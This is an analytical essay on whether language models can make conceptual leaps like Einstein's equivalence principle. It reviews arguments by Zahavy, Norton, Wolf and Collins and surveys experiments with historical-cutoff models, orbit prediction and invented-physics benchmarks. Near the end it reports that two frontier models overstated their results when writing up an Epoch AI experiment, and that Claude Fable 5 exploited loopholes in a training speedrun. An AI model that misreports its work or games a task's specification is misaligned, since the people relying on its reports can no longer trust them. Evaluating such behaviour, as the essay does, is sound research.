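Norton's work also raises a difficulty for Zahavy's diagram, in which the jump ends at an axiom from which the rest follows. In *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, Norton calls the equivalence principle and its companions a dubious logical foundation for the finished theory. The principle guided Einstein well until it led him to a theory that violated the conservation of momentum, and he then relied on more prosaic rules, including conservation. So the happiest thought was a guide that he later had to supplement and correct. This matters for judging machines because a model could make the same kind of suggestion without producing anything that looks like an axiom.

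Norton agrees with Zahavy on another point. He thinks that once the equivalence principle had led Einstein to build gravity into the structure of space and time, a few further requirements lead almost uniquely to general relativity: agreement with Newton for weak gravity, conservation of energy and momentum, and the condition that gravitational energy itself produces gravity. This fits Zahavy's view that a machine could have done the later work and that Einstein's 1907 decision is the part that needs explaining.

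Balani and Panda report an objection by a critic they cite as Zheng-Xin, who points to the physicist Richard Feynman's reconstruction of general relativity. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, treated gravity as the exchange of a massless particle with two units of spin, and reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, without the elevator thought experiment. Nobody could have done this in 1907, when quantum field theory did not exist, and Feynman knew which equations he was looking for. His derivation still shows that the theory can be reached from premises that have nothing to do with falling.

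### Whether physics gave no error signal

Zahavy is right that no measurement in 1907 required a new theory of gravity. But Einstein had found that the repaired theories contradicted the law that all bodies fall alike, which was also a signal. One commenter called the idea that the signal was weak totally false, because once an object's mass depends on who is observing it, a theory of gravity has to give every observer a consistent account of how things fall. Zahavy partly concedes this by allowing that an AI searching the literature could flag clashes between theories.

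The part he doesn't concede holds up well. Poincaré and Minkowski faced the same clash and were content with small repairs, so physicists could tell from the signal that something had to change, but not what. The *Book Review* attributes the difference between Einstein and other theorists mainly to "the priority he assigned to the equivalence principle". He treated a law as exact when others would allow deviations too small to measure. The ability in dispute is then a kind of scientific judgement about which regularities to keep when they can't all be kept. Language models may be poor at that, but the absence of an error signal doesn't explain why they would be.

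What about Schmidhuber's theory of discovery as compression? There is a standard way of measuring how far a theory compresses what it describes, minimum description length, which adds up two quantities:

total length = length of the theory + length of the data when described with the theory's help

Each wrong prediction lengthens the description of the data, because the description has to include a correction. A theory that predicts everything perfectly but runs to a thousand pages scores badly on its own length. A learner that follows this rule looks for any change that reduces the sum of the two lengths.

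Zahavy's claim that the Newtonian loss was close to zero refers to the second quantity. The first, the length of the theory, could still shrink. A full statement of physics in 1907 had to include Newton's gravity, the separate fact that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, Maxwell's fields, special relativity and, since these did not fit together, some rule about which of them to use when. A theory that treated the two masses as one and removed the conflict would make that statement shorter. A system that compresses theories as well as data would therefore have had a reason to work on gravity, so the lack of anomalies does not refute Schmidhuber.

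It is less clear that such a system would have recognised the answer. Explaining why the two masses are equal saves only the one line needed to state it, while the geometry of curved space and time takes many lines. General relativity may well have been the longer description of the evidence available in 1907, since its only gain in accuracy would have been to account for Mercury's small discrepancy. It became the shorter one as measurements came in that Newton's theory could fit only with ad hoc additions. Zahavy's objection that the simplicity was visible only in hindsight is therefore stronger than it first looks, though it counts against compression as a guide during the search, not as an explanation of why the theory won. Compression is also a rule for comparing hypotheses, so something else has to propose them.

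Balani and Panda go further and try to explain what, other than having a body, makes a thinker give up an old rule. They point out that compression doesn't penalize a theory for its predictions where nobody has yet measured, which is true if the system counts only data. In their view, Planck gave up classical physics because its prediction of infinite energy was intolerable. This history is doubtful, because they themselves note that Planck had a formula that fitted the measurements before he introduced quanta, and historians generally give the infinite prediction little part in his thinking in 1900. Norton, citing Thomas Kuhn, adds that it was far from clear to Planck that a revolution had begun.

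They conclude from this case that a system can produce a new axiom only if being wrong makes it use physical energy, and more energy the further it is from the truth. A language model fails this condition, since it uses as much energy on a false sentence as on a true one. They cite an experiment by Ahmed Gamal Eldin in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered every question of a familiar kind correctly but only 17 per cent of those that went beyond its likely training. The spread of its next-word probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, hardly differed between the two. This is good evidence that the measure is a poor guide to when a question is beyond a model's ability. But the condition would also have ruled out Einstein, since in 1907 he had almost no measurable error that could have increased his energy use.

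### Whether a theorist needs a body

Einstein himself supplies a better counterexample than Planck. In March 1905 he proposed that light of high frequency behaves as if it consisted of separate packets of energy, and Norton reconstructs how he got there. Take n particles moving independently in a box of volume V₀. The chance that all of them happen to be in a smaller part of it, of volume V, is (V/V₀)ⁿ. Ludwig Boltzmann's link between probability and entropy, a quantity physicists can work out from measurements of heat, turns this into a difference in entropy:

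S − S₀ = k n log(V/V₀)

where k is a constant. Einstein then worked out the same difference for heat radiation of frequency ν and total energy E, using measured properties of the radiation, and got

S − S₀ = k (E/hν) log(V/V₀)

The two expressions match if n = E/hν, which means the radiation behaves like n independent particles, each with energy hν. Einstein knew this pattern well from his work on gases and dilute solutions, so he recognised it.

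Einstein's proposal of light quanta broke with accepted physics as much as the equivalence principle did, because a century of evidence favoured light waves. He reached it by noticing that two formulas had the same form and taking the resemblance seriously, without imagining a fall or a sensation. The case supports part of Zahavy's argument, since Einstein was not repairing a failed prediction, but it counts against another part, since he was working with symbols.

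Farmer calls such a step "identity abduction", in which someone infers that two separately developed structures are the same. He suggests that a good change of representation can expose the match without any contact with the physical world. His Abduction Loop is a procedure for machines that represents a result in several forms, extracts recurring patterns, removes differences in notation, searches other fields for the same pattern, proposes an identity and then tries to refute it. If the evidence is weak, the system should propose nothing. Farmer presents this as a design to test and does not claim that current models have general scientific creativity. Balani and Panda think the equivalence principle may also be an identity abduction, since it recognizes inertial and gravitational mass as one quantity.

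Zahavy could answer that light quanta and equivalence are different kinds of discovery, and that only the second needs a simulated world, but a simulation would not have established the equivalence principle in 1907. Any physicist could have worked out that a ray of light curves towards the floor of an accelerating cabin. The accepted theory predicted that light would travel straight in a cabin standing on Earth, because Maxwell's equations gave gravity no effect on light. An AI that experimented in a faithful simulator of 1907 physics would therefore have found a difference between the two cabins and could reasonably have rejected the equivalence principle. As Norton stresses, Einstein's claim was strong because he extended it from falling bodies to all processes, including those involving fields. If the simulator instead followed the true laws of gravity, its builders would have put the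 answer in. Training a model on video would not help either, because light bends far too little in a room for the effect to be visible.

Several commenters thought any such deficit would be easy to fix, because a developer can train a model on more video than anyone could watch in a lifetime. Others doubted that this would amount to experience, and one said that seeing the Grand Canyon on film had not come close to being there. Another pointed out that an ordinary chatbot can already describe free fall as feeling like floating in space. But its training data includes accounts of Einstein and astronauts, so this is not evidence that a model could have made the connection before them.

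The most awkward objection came from a reader who pointed out that people make creative leaps in mathematics without a physical experience to start from. Zahavy allows that in mathematics the starting experience may be "grounded in high-dimensional topology". If an abstract space can replace sensation there, why couldn't a language model develop one that does the same for physics? Zahavy's only reply in the paper is that physics studies external reality. That is a reason to test a theory by experiment eventually, but it doesn't show that nobody could think of the theory without having physically experienced its subject matter.

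### Whether an agent is still a language model

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. One commenter accepted all of Zahavy's premises but thought the conclusion harmless, because frontier agents are not just LLMs and are getting better at handling images and simulations. Another compared a model without an environment to a brain in a vat and had seen agents do surprising things inside game engines. Others disagreed, insisting that every such system still produces one word after another, whatever surrounds it.

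Zahavy applies his conclusion to such agents too, so he could exempt one only if it made its discovery by experimenting in a simulated world. Most agents can write a small physics simulation, so one would have to check what the agent did in each case. One commenter pointed out that an agent with a simulator must still work out which rules to change and what to change them to.

Zahavy gives no argument from the architecture of language models to justify the word "structurally", but his readers offered two. A language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay fixed while people use it. One commenter defined intuition as a reorganisation of one's concepts, which fixed weights would make impossible after training. But a model can use its own earlier reasoning, such as a distinction it made a page ago, and developers can train it again on what it finds. Fixed weights are a handicap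 in a project that lasts eight years, as Einstein's did, but they don't obviously prevent a model from having an idea that takes only an afternoon.

The other argument is that a model chooses its words by probability, and a surprising idea is by definition improbable. If an idea carries 100 bits of surprise, a model sampling at random will produce it once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. The calculation is correct for an idea that has to appear all at once, but in reconstructions from the historical record, Einstein reached his idea in steps. He wanted a theory in which all bodies fall exactly alike, the available theories did not provide this, and he knew of a case in which a field appears or disappears depending on the observer's motion. Each step is much less surprising given the ones before it. The commenters had a similar dispute about jokes. One held that a punchline is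 a sideways leap that current models can't make, and another answered that bigger models of the same design are funnier. Neither had measurements, but if the second is right, the design was not the obstacle.

### How one could measure a jump

A commenter who wanted numbers wrote, "Literally an opinion of one dude". *Position* is a position paper and does not need an experiment, but the complaint still has force because Zahavy does not say how to recognise a jump if a machine made one. Without that, nobody can show him to be wrong.

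As a remedy, the same commenter proposed defining a jump loosely enough that scientists make some every year, since otherwise one might as well conclude that humans can't jump. The next step would be to collect the jumps in papers from 2026 and see whether a model whose training data end in 2025 can find them with as little help as possible. Thomas Wolf, in his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, had suggested testing models on a recent discovery they could not yet know about. Experiments with historical language models apply the same idea to older science.

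The proposal is good, but it has two problems. First, the help is hard to keep small, because a well-chosen question often contains most of the discovery. Asking a model whether gravity might depend on the observer's motion would have given away much of what Einstein found. Second, it isn't obvious what score would match human ability. Thousands of physicists knew the relevant facts in 1907, and one of them had the idea. A model that had it once in a thousand runs would be doing well by that standard, but only if it could also tell which of its thousand ideas was the good one. Some commenters suggested having a model generate ideas at high randomness and criticise them at low randomness, though one doubted that current models could assess their own ideas honestly enough.

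Researchers have measured simpler kinds of abduction. In a 2025 benchmark cited by Balani and Panda, Sun and Saparov asked models for correct hypotheses that were no more complicated than necessary. The models did reasonably well in simple artificial worlds and much worse in complicated ones, even after extra training with automatically checked answers. In the puzzles of Shi and colleagues, three commercial models gave the natural completion in 106 of 108 trials when nothing ruled it out, so they had a default to overcome when they later solved the constrained versions. Shi and colleagues treat this as one step of four. They have not yet measured whether a new structure agrees with later observations or how one jump affects the next, though they have defined both.

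Claims that AI has made discoveries face the same demand. The mathematician Elchanan Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that claims about language models deriving new science are not rigorous, because no possible finding would refute them. Outsiders can't search the training data to see whether a result was already there, and often can't repeat the experiment. The writer Ian Leslie (2026) makes a similar complaint about both camps in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*. He says sceptics redefine reasoning whenever a machine does it, while enthusiasts respond to every gap with "not yet", which no evidence can contradict either. One commenter defended "not yet" on the grounds that models have repeatedly gone from being unable to do something, to doing it badly, to doing it well. That is a sensible reason to doubt any particular claim that models can't do something, but it doesn't establish whether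 Zahavy's claim is true.

### Whether AI needs to jump

Some readers thought the question hardly mattered in practice. *LLMs Can't Jump and They Shouldn't Have To* accepts that Zahavy is probably right about the limitation but disagrees about what to do next. The essay appeared on the technology site Hacker Noon on 17 August, according to the news aggregator Ground News (2026). It proposes dividing the work along Zahavy's own lines: models read the literature and pick out contradictions, a person proposes an explanation, and models check what follows from it. The essay argues that in many fields the obstacle is that the relevant paper was published years ago, in a journal nobody in the field reads and under a different name for the same mechanism, and that models are good at finding such papers.

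The essay supports this with Einstein's years at the Swiss patent office, from 1902 to 1909, where he examined electrical inventions, including devices for synchronising distant clocks. The historian Peter Galison has argued that this work contributed to special relativity, and the essay concludes that Einstein made the jump using material his surroundings provided. The general point is sound, but the example is weaker because, on Norton's account, clocks came into Einstein's thinking at the very end of a long struggle with electrodynamics and served mainly to make a strange result acceptable to readers.

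The essay's other model is chess, in which teams of a human and a computer for a time beat computers playing alone. The essay acknowledges that the programs later caught up. Its own division of labour likewise lasts only as long as Zahavy is right about what machines can't do. The essay also gives models the job of turning scattered anomalies into a well-posed puzzle, which was a large part of what Einstein did in 1907 if Norton's history is correct.

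None of this contradicts the thesis, and Zahavy wrote on X that teaching AI to jump was not necessarily the most urgent task. The disagreement is with Wolf, who thinks that one or two great shifts a year account for most scientific progress and that "the rest is mostly noise". He gives no measurements for this, and Einstein's own work is evidence against it. General relativity depended on Riemann's geometry and on patient measurements of falling bodies, and Einstein would not have considered either to be noise.

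### Obedience, conviction and a shared language

Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had made much the same argument as Zahavy ten months earlier. He was answering a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would soon compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He had been an excellent student and then, to his dismay, a mediocre researcher, and he came to think the two were connected. In his view, good students work out what the examiner wants, while someone like Copernicus asks whether everyone is wrong. He saw nothing in the way developers train or test models that would reward asking this.

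Wolf chose his examples to exclude easy victories for AI. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game astonished experts, but Wolf considered it a brilliant answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go. He said the equivalent of Einstein's work would be to invent Go, a comparison he repeated to Fortune (2025) that June. He also predicted that AI would soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said he would not count it. His position is therefore hard to refute with theorems, though he would accept a link between unrelated fields that opens up a new area of mathematics. His remark that models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts described early 2025 and is now out of date.

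Wolf's diagnosis, unlike Zahavy's, leaves room for the same kind of model to do better, which matters for the strong claim. If the trouble is that developers reward agreement, they could reward something else. Wolf's picture of Einstein is doubtful, though. Norton lists the power of breaking rules among his four myths. Einstein kept Maxwell's equations unchanged and revised what he had to in order to save them. Part of Norton's advice for making discoveries as Einstein did is to master all the science that came before. Wolf asks for "a B student" who sees what everyone else has missed, but Einstein could see it because he knew the material so well.

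Leslie thinks LLMs lack conviction. He develops Zahavy's brief remark about Kepler and adds Michael Faraday, whose Christian belief in an orderly creation encouraged him to look for unity among the forces of nature. Einstein wanted the universe to be one thing, so he kept looking until he found that it was. Leslie compares him with Winston Churchill, who had poor judgement but rare insight, according to the novelist C. P. Snow, and who saw the danger of Hitler when more sensible people did not. Leslie asks whether a machine could want something to be true in this way.

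The comparison with Churchill weakens his argument. As Leslie says, Churchill was just as convinced about Gallipoli and about keeping India, and a conviction that leads to both triumph and disaster is not a way of finding the truth. Einstein's convictions also had mixed results. He hoped general relativity would make all motion relative and explain inertia by the pull of distant matter. According to Norton, there is growing agreement that the theory doesn't achieve the first in any interesting way, and Einstein himself later judged that he had not fully achieved the second. His conviction did keep him working for eight years. Developers can build a machine that sticks to an assumption, whether or not it feels anything about it, but the difficulty is in choosing an assumption worth pursuing for that long.

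In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins argues that the intelligence LLMs lack belongs to groups rather than individuals, just as English belongs to its speakers and no single one of them controls how it changes. He begins with BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found the pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations to trust and what would count as a result. Collins thinks computers excel where scientists have settled such matters. He calls this "hypernormal" science and includes much of molecular biology in it, including the prediction of how proteins fold. At the frontier, researchers are still deciding what to look for, and they do it by talking to one another and inventing words as they go.

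Collins's evidence comes from his long acquaintance with physicists who search for gravitational waves. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) returns to a 2014 study in which these physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper. Their reasons drew heavily on what specialists tell one another in conversation, which a model trained on published text would miss. This deficiency is more concrete than a lack of bodily sensation, and one can test for it by asking a model which papers in a field the experts don't take seriously. It is also easier to fix, because a model that takes part in a laboratory's meetings and reads its messages has access to much of that talk. Collins himself answers "not yet" to the question of whether machines can completely mimic human intelligence.

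Collins and Zahavy both think that new science needs something existing language can't supply. Collins thinks an AI would have to get it from a community of scientists, and Zahavy from a simulated elevator. Einstein's description of his happiest thought is a problem for both of them, because he made a new claim in words that every physicist of 1907 already used: observer, field, rest, acceleration. He needed a community to teach him those words and later to test his claim, and an AI would need at least the testing. But a community can test an idea only after someone has had it, so the lack of that test can't be what stops a model from having one.

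## Experiments that hide a known discovery from the model

Researchers have tried several ways of testing a model on a known discovery that, if they have been careful, it can't have read about. Some train a model only on old books and newspapers. Others train one on simulated planets and check whether it has worked out Newton's law of gravity. Still others have a model study an invented world with its own laws. The research group Epoch AI asked models to match an invention too recent for them to have read about.

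### Hassabis's test and its three dates

The best-known proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity. He meant this as a test of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people in every kind of intellectual work. This version appears in Zhang Jiaxin's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a feature in *Nature*. At Google's developer conference in May, Hassabis described the test with special relativity and a cut-off of 1905, according to Mentat's *The Einstein test*. He said that current systems "clearly can't" do it. In July, Huxiu's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) discussed special relativity with a cut-off of 1901.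 Hassabis made the test popular, but Mentat notes that a 2025 paper had already described a similar one.

A model with a 1911 cut-off would start after the step that Zahavy thinks a machine cannot take. It could have read Einstein's 1907 survey, which introduced the equivalence principle, and his 1911 paper, which returned to the bending of light. It would still have to treat gravity as geometry, as Einstein began to do in 1912, and then find the field equations. Success would be astonishing, but Zahavy could say that the model had taken the crucial assumption from its training data.

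The other two cut-offs, 1901 and 1905, test the discovery of special relativity, which Zahavy mentions only in passing. He stresses the lack of anomalies in the case of gravity, but that hardly applies here, because by around 1900 experiments had failed to detect the ether and the theory of magnets was awkward. The choice between the two dates matters because Hendrik Lorentz published the fullest version of his equations for moving bodies in 1904. A model trained on them would have most of the mathematics of special relativity and would need to reinterpret it, whereas a model with a 1901 cut-off would have less to go on. None of these versions uses the 1906 cut-off that Zahavy's own example needs.

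The Huxiu commentary argues that a model would fail the 1901 version however much computing power it had. The literature of the time took the ether for granted, so the model would keep proposing better ether theories. If it did suggest that there was no ether, that would be one idea in a long list, and the model could not tell that it was the one to pursue. The first argument would also imply that Einstein could not have abandoned the ether, since he had read the same literature. The second is better, and it fits the result of the experiment closest to the one Hassabis described.

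### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, spent about a month building Machina Mirabilis from texts written before 1900. He calls the model GPT-1900 in the descriptions he published with its files. One of these, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, lists its size as 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training.

Hla first trained the model to predict about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text, then trained it on physics texts of the period, and then taught it to follow instructions. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* explains that the model received evidence about radioactive decay, the radiation given off by hot bodies, and the photoelectric effect, and had to reason out why nineteenth-century physics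 could not account for this evidence.

In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light is a wave, a brighter light should knock them out with more energy. Philipp Lenard found in 1902 that a brighter light only knocks out more of them, and Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in packets. Researchers testing a model trained only on text up to 1899 have to give it Lenard's result.

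Hla's model gave some striking answers. One was that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses, and another was that light "must be composed of disconnected parts". Both come close to Einstein's answer, but books from before 1900 also describe Newton's theory that light is a stream of particles, so the model could have picked up the phrasing there. Neither answer contains anything like Einstein's rule linking the energy of each packet to the light's frequency. More often the model imitated the style of its sources. Mentat mentions an explanation of particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

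Hla also gave the model the elevator thought experiment, so it did not have to imagine the observation, but it still could not reliably explain it. Hla concluded that the model's near misses were "sophisticated plausibility matching rather than genuine physical intuition". That seems right for this model, which occasionally produced the right idea among many wrong ones but couldn't build on it. The Huxiu commentary describes the same problem of choice.

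### Why a small model's failure says little

The experiment would be stronger evidence if the model were good at the physics it was trained on. A natural control is to ask it questions that a student in 1899 could have answered. If it can't use pre-1900 mechanics to work out how a pendulum behaves in an accelerating cabin, nobody should expect it to reinterpret gravity. GPT-1900 is also poorly suited to long arguments because it can process only 2,048 tokens at once, or a few pages. Einstein reached his idea through several earlier ones, and a model can't do the same if the start of its argument drops out of its input after a few pages.

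It was also trained on the wrong texts. Its sister model *GPT-1905*, which is the same size and has a later cut-off, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English-language books and newspapers, but much of the physics that Einstein studied was in German.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described a larger historical model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. This cutoff rules out Hassabis's test, since newspapers had made general relativity famous in 1919. They suggested testing the model on later inventions instead, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, but in April 2026 they reported no results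 for these.

They did test whether a model that knows nothing about digital computers can learn to program. They showed it a few short Python programs, asked for new ones, and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. It solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, it saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Models trained on the web did far better. But the historical models improved slowly and steadily as they grew, so a researcher who tested only the smallest would have been too pessimistic.

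Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, with the same design and amount of computing. The historical model did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered closed about half of that gap. The twin would make a good control for discovery tests. It has presumably read many explanations of Einstein's elevator thought experiment, so if it still can't explain coherently what the thought experiment implies, the historical model's failure shows only that models of this size are bad at physics.

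Another of their measurements could make the search for relativity easier to score. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated the model's surprise at each one, meaning how improbable it rated the words. Surprise rose after 1930, most of all for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. One could do the same with a model trained only on texts up to 1906, comparing the statement that gravity and acceleration are locally the same with false statements written in the same style. Lower surprise at the true statement would mean the model had recognised a good idea, which is a much smaller achievement than coming up with it. But a small model might manage that, and the test would produce a numerical score instead of a collection of near misses.

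Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be more than three years behind the ones Zahavy was writing about, and less text is available for a cut-off of 1906 than for one of 1930. Poor scans make the shortage worse. For the same computing, text from ordinary scanning software gives a model only 30 per cent of the benefit of human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raises this to about 70 per cent. Unless developers learn to get much more out of the same text, it may be impossible to build a historical model as strong as a current one, and so to test Zahavy's claim about the models of 2026 directly.

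### How later knowledge gets in

Modern text can get into a training set of old books because libraries sometimes record the wrong date and later editions may add introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues used a program to flag documents with anachronistic phrases, then removed them. An earlier version of their model could still name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Newer scanning software, which uses a language model to transcribe pages, makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

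Later knowledge can also leak in when the model is taught to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter-writing, but then had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate the answers. After this training, the earlier version of their model answered in numbered lists like those on websites. Hla's reinforcement learning carries a similar risk, because whoever decides which answers to reward already knows how the physics turned out. The training data for the standard version of GPT-1900 also includes some text from after 1900, so Hla trained a separate series of models on strictly older material.

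These leaks matter much more when a model succeeds than when it fails, because leaked knowledge could only have helped it. A few stray documents hardly affect a study of how people wrote in 1900, but a single footnote could reveal the equivalence principle. If a historical model ever proposed the principle, people would first dispute whether the idea came from its training data. That doubt already applies to the near misses of Hla's model, though not to its failures.

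### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

One can also train a model on the motion of planets instead of old texts. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which made their positions predictable. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses by a force that also explained the tides and the flight of a cannonball. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that had learned to predict orbits would also learn the force behind them.

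They simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions in new solar systems.

Good predictions don't show how a model arrives at them, so Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned something new. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future motion depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, together called the system's state. They created 100 small datasets in which every answer was a simple function of the state, trained a fresh copy of the model on each, and compared the copies' predictions for other orbits. If the model had organised its knowledge around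 the state, the copies should give similar predictions for orbits with similar states. Their predictions for such orbits often differed, and they often gave similar predictions for orbits whose states were very different.

They also trained the model to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, and the model did badly on the rest. They next trained it on 10,000 other solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. In one sample of solar systems, the formula that best described the model's predictions was

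F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all. Each of the five samples produced a different formula. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple learner the true state instead, the same search found Newton's law every time. The cosines themselves probably mean little, since a program told to find a formula for disorderly numbers will find some formula. The important result is that no one law describes the model's predictions.

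An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why a model can predict well without understanding much. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves and later had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Predicting the next move requires knowing only part of the board, so training does not push a model to learn the rest.

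Zhang dates the orbit experiment to July 2026 and credits it to Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT economist and computer scientist, and colleagues. Mullainathan is the senior author of the July 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues, and Zhang's description matches that study, including the different wrong law for each group of planets. The 2026 date is almost certainly a mistake, so there is no newer orbit result. The study's findings are narrower than the headlines suggest. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa explains that the team asked only whether AI had made the leap from prediction to understanding "so far," not whether it could.

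In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 slices and given each slice its own token. An untrained model treats slice 3,000 as no closer to slice 3,001 than to slice 12, so it must learn from examples which slices are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned only an imprecise map of space. Without an accurate distance between two bodies, a model can't work out a force that depends on it.

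Liu and colleagues fed their own transformers plain numbers and added a little noise during training, so that the models learned to correct small errors before they built up. They then searched the models' internal activity for quantities that a physicist would recognise. In a model given the last 100 positions, the researchers could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly, so the model had learned Kepler's description of the orbit. In a model given only the last two positions, they could read off the force almost perfectly but the ellipse only roughly, so it had learned Newton's. Two positions are enough for Newton's description because together they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

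This shows that a transformer can represent Newton's force, so the earlier failure did not come from a fixed limit of the design. It is weaker evidence that a model could discover the force by itself. The restriction to two positions came from people who knew that Newton's equation needs no more. Liu and colleagues also had to know what a force was to look for it, and they point out that their network never writes down an equation. Vafa and colleagues had avoided this kind of search because they wanted to test whether a model uses a quantity when it learns a new task, and a model can contain a quantity without using it.

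The models with the longer view predicted orbits better, because noise has less effect on an ellipse fitted to many points. Choosing the model with the smallest errors would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's ellipses over Newton's law, which supports Zahavy's argument about induction. But the training data contained only orbits, and the advantage of Newton's law is that it also covers tides and cannonballs. Training a model to predict all three with one set of rules might have favored Newton's law. According to Zhang, Mullainathan now suggests judging scientific AI by the simplicity and range of its theories as well as by its accuracy, which would reward a model for moving from Kepler to Newton.

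### Invented laws of nature

None of these orbit models uses language or can run experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests a language-model agent that does both. The agent experiments in a simulated world, then submits a law as a short program, with an explanation in words. The test compares the program's predictions with the simulation, and another language model marks the explanation out of ten. Since the designers choose the simulated world's laws, textbook physics may not help.

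In one of the 11 public worlds, gravity weakens in proportion to distance (1/r), whereas ours weakens with the square of distance. In one published example, an agent found this law, worked out which of two unnamed properties produced the pull and which resisted it, and explained that gravity would naturally take this form in a flat, two-dimensional world. The agent achieved much more than the orbit model did. The experiment also fits Zahavy's recommendation, because the agent could act in a simulation. But the agent knew that there was a law to find, and the mathematics of two-dimensional gravity is in textbooks. Like the mechanic who suspects the fan belt, it had to recognise which known idea applied.

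Such tests avoid most of the trouble with leaks, and researchers can use them on the strongest models available. They are also easy for outsiders to check. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) makes public its prompts, the models' answers, the judges' verdicts and the plans that the researchers registered before they began. That answers part of Mossel's complaint that nobody can verify claims about machine discovery. But an invented world can't easily include a law that needs a concept nobody has yet, because its designers have to think of the law first.

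### A training method that the models had not seen

Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on a recent human invention they had not seen, a better method for training AI models. It asked them to invent a method as good and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up.

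Unlike Einstein in 1907, the models had an error signal, because they could try a method and measure how well it worked. Something other than a missing signal therefore kept them from finding the human method. If that method contained a new concept, as Zahavy could reply, the error signal did not help the models jump to it, and the lack of one in 1907 explains less than he suggests. If it contained no new concept, the models failed in the conditions where he thinks AlphaEvolve excels, at something they should be able to do by his account.

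The reason may be that AlphaEvolve can score large numbers of small changes, whereas a serious test of a training method takes time and money, which limited how many attempts the models in Epoch AI's study could make. Claude Fable 5 did far better where tests took less time and money. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a contest to train a small image-recognition network to 94 per cent accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Fable set the best result, though it also exploited loopholes in the task.

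It is also unclear how much of the shortfall came from a lack of ideas. Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew of the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, so some of the difficulty must lie in making the method work. Yet The Decoder's article *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did the later stages of another OpenAI model's training on its own, from a fairly vague instruction. In the same article, Anthropic describes Claude as able to handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, a division of labour that Zahavy would recognise. OpenAI was cautious too, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts none of the GPT-5.6 models at the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

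The comparison with people is harsh on the models because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked. Its inventors were among many researchers looking for improvements at the time, and most of the others presumably found nothing as good. Judging whether 15 per cent is a poor score would require giving a number of human researchers the same starting point and budget and seeing how many did better. The sample is also small, with only two models and one invention.

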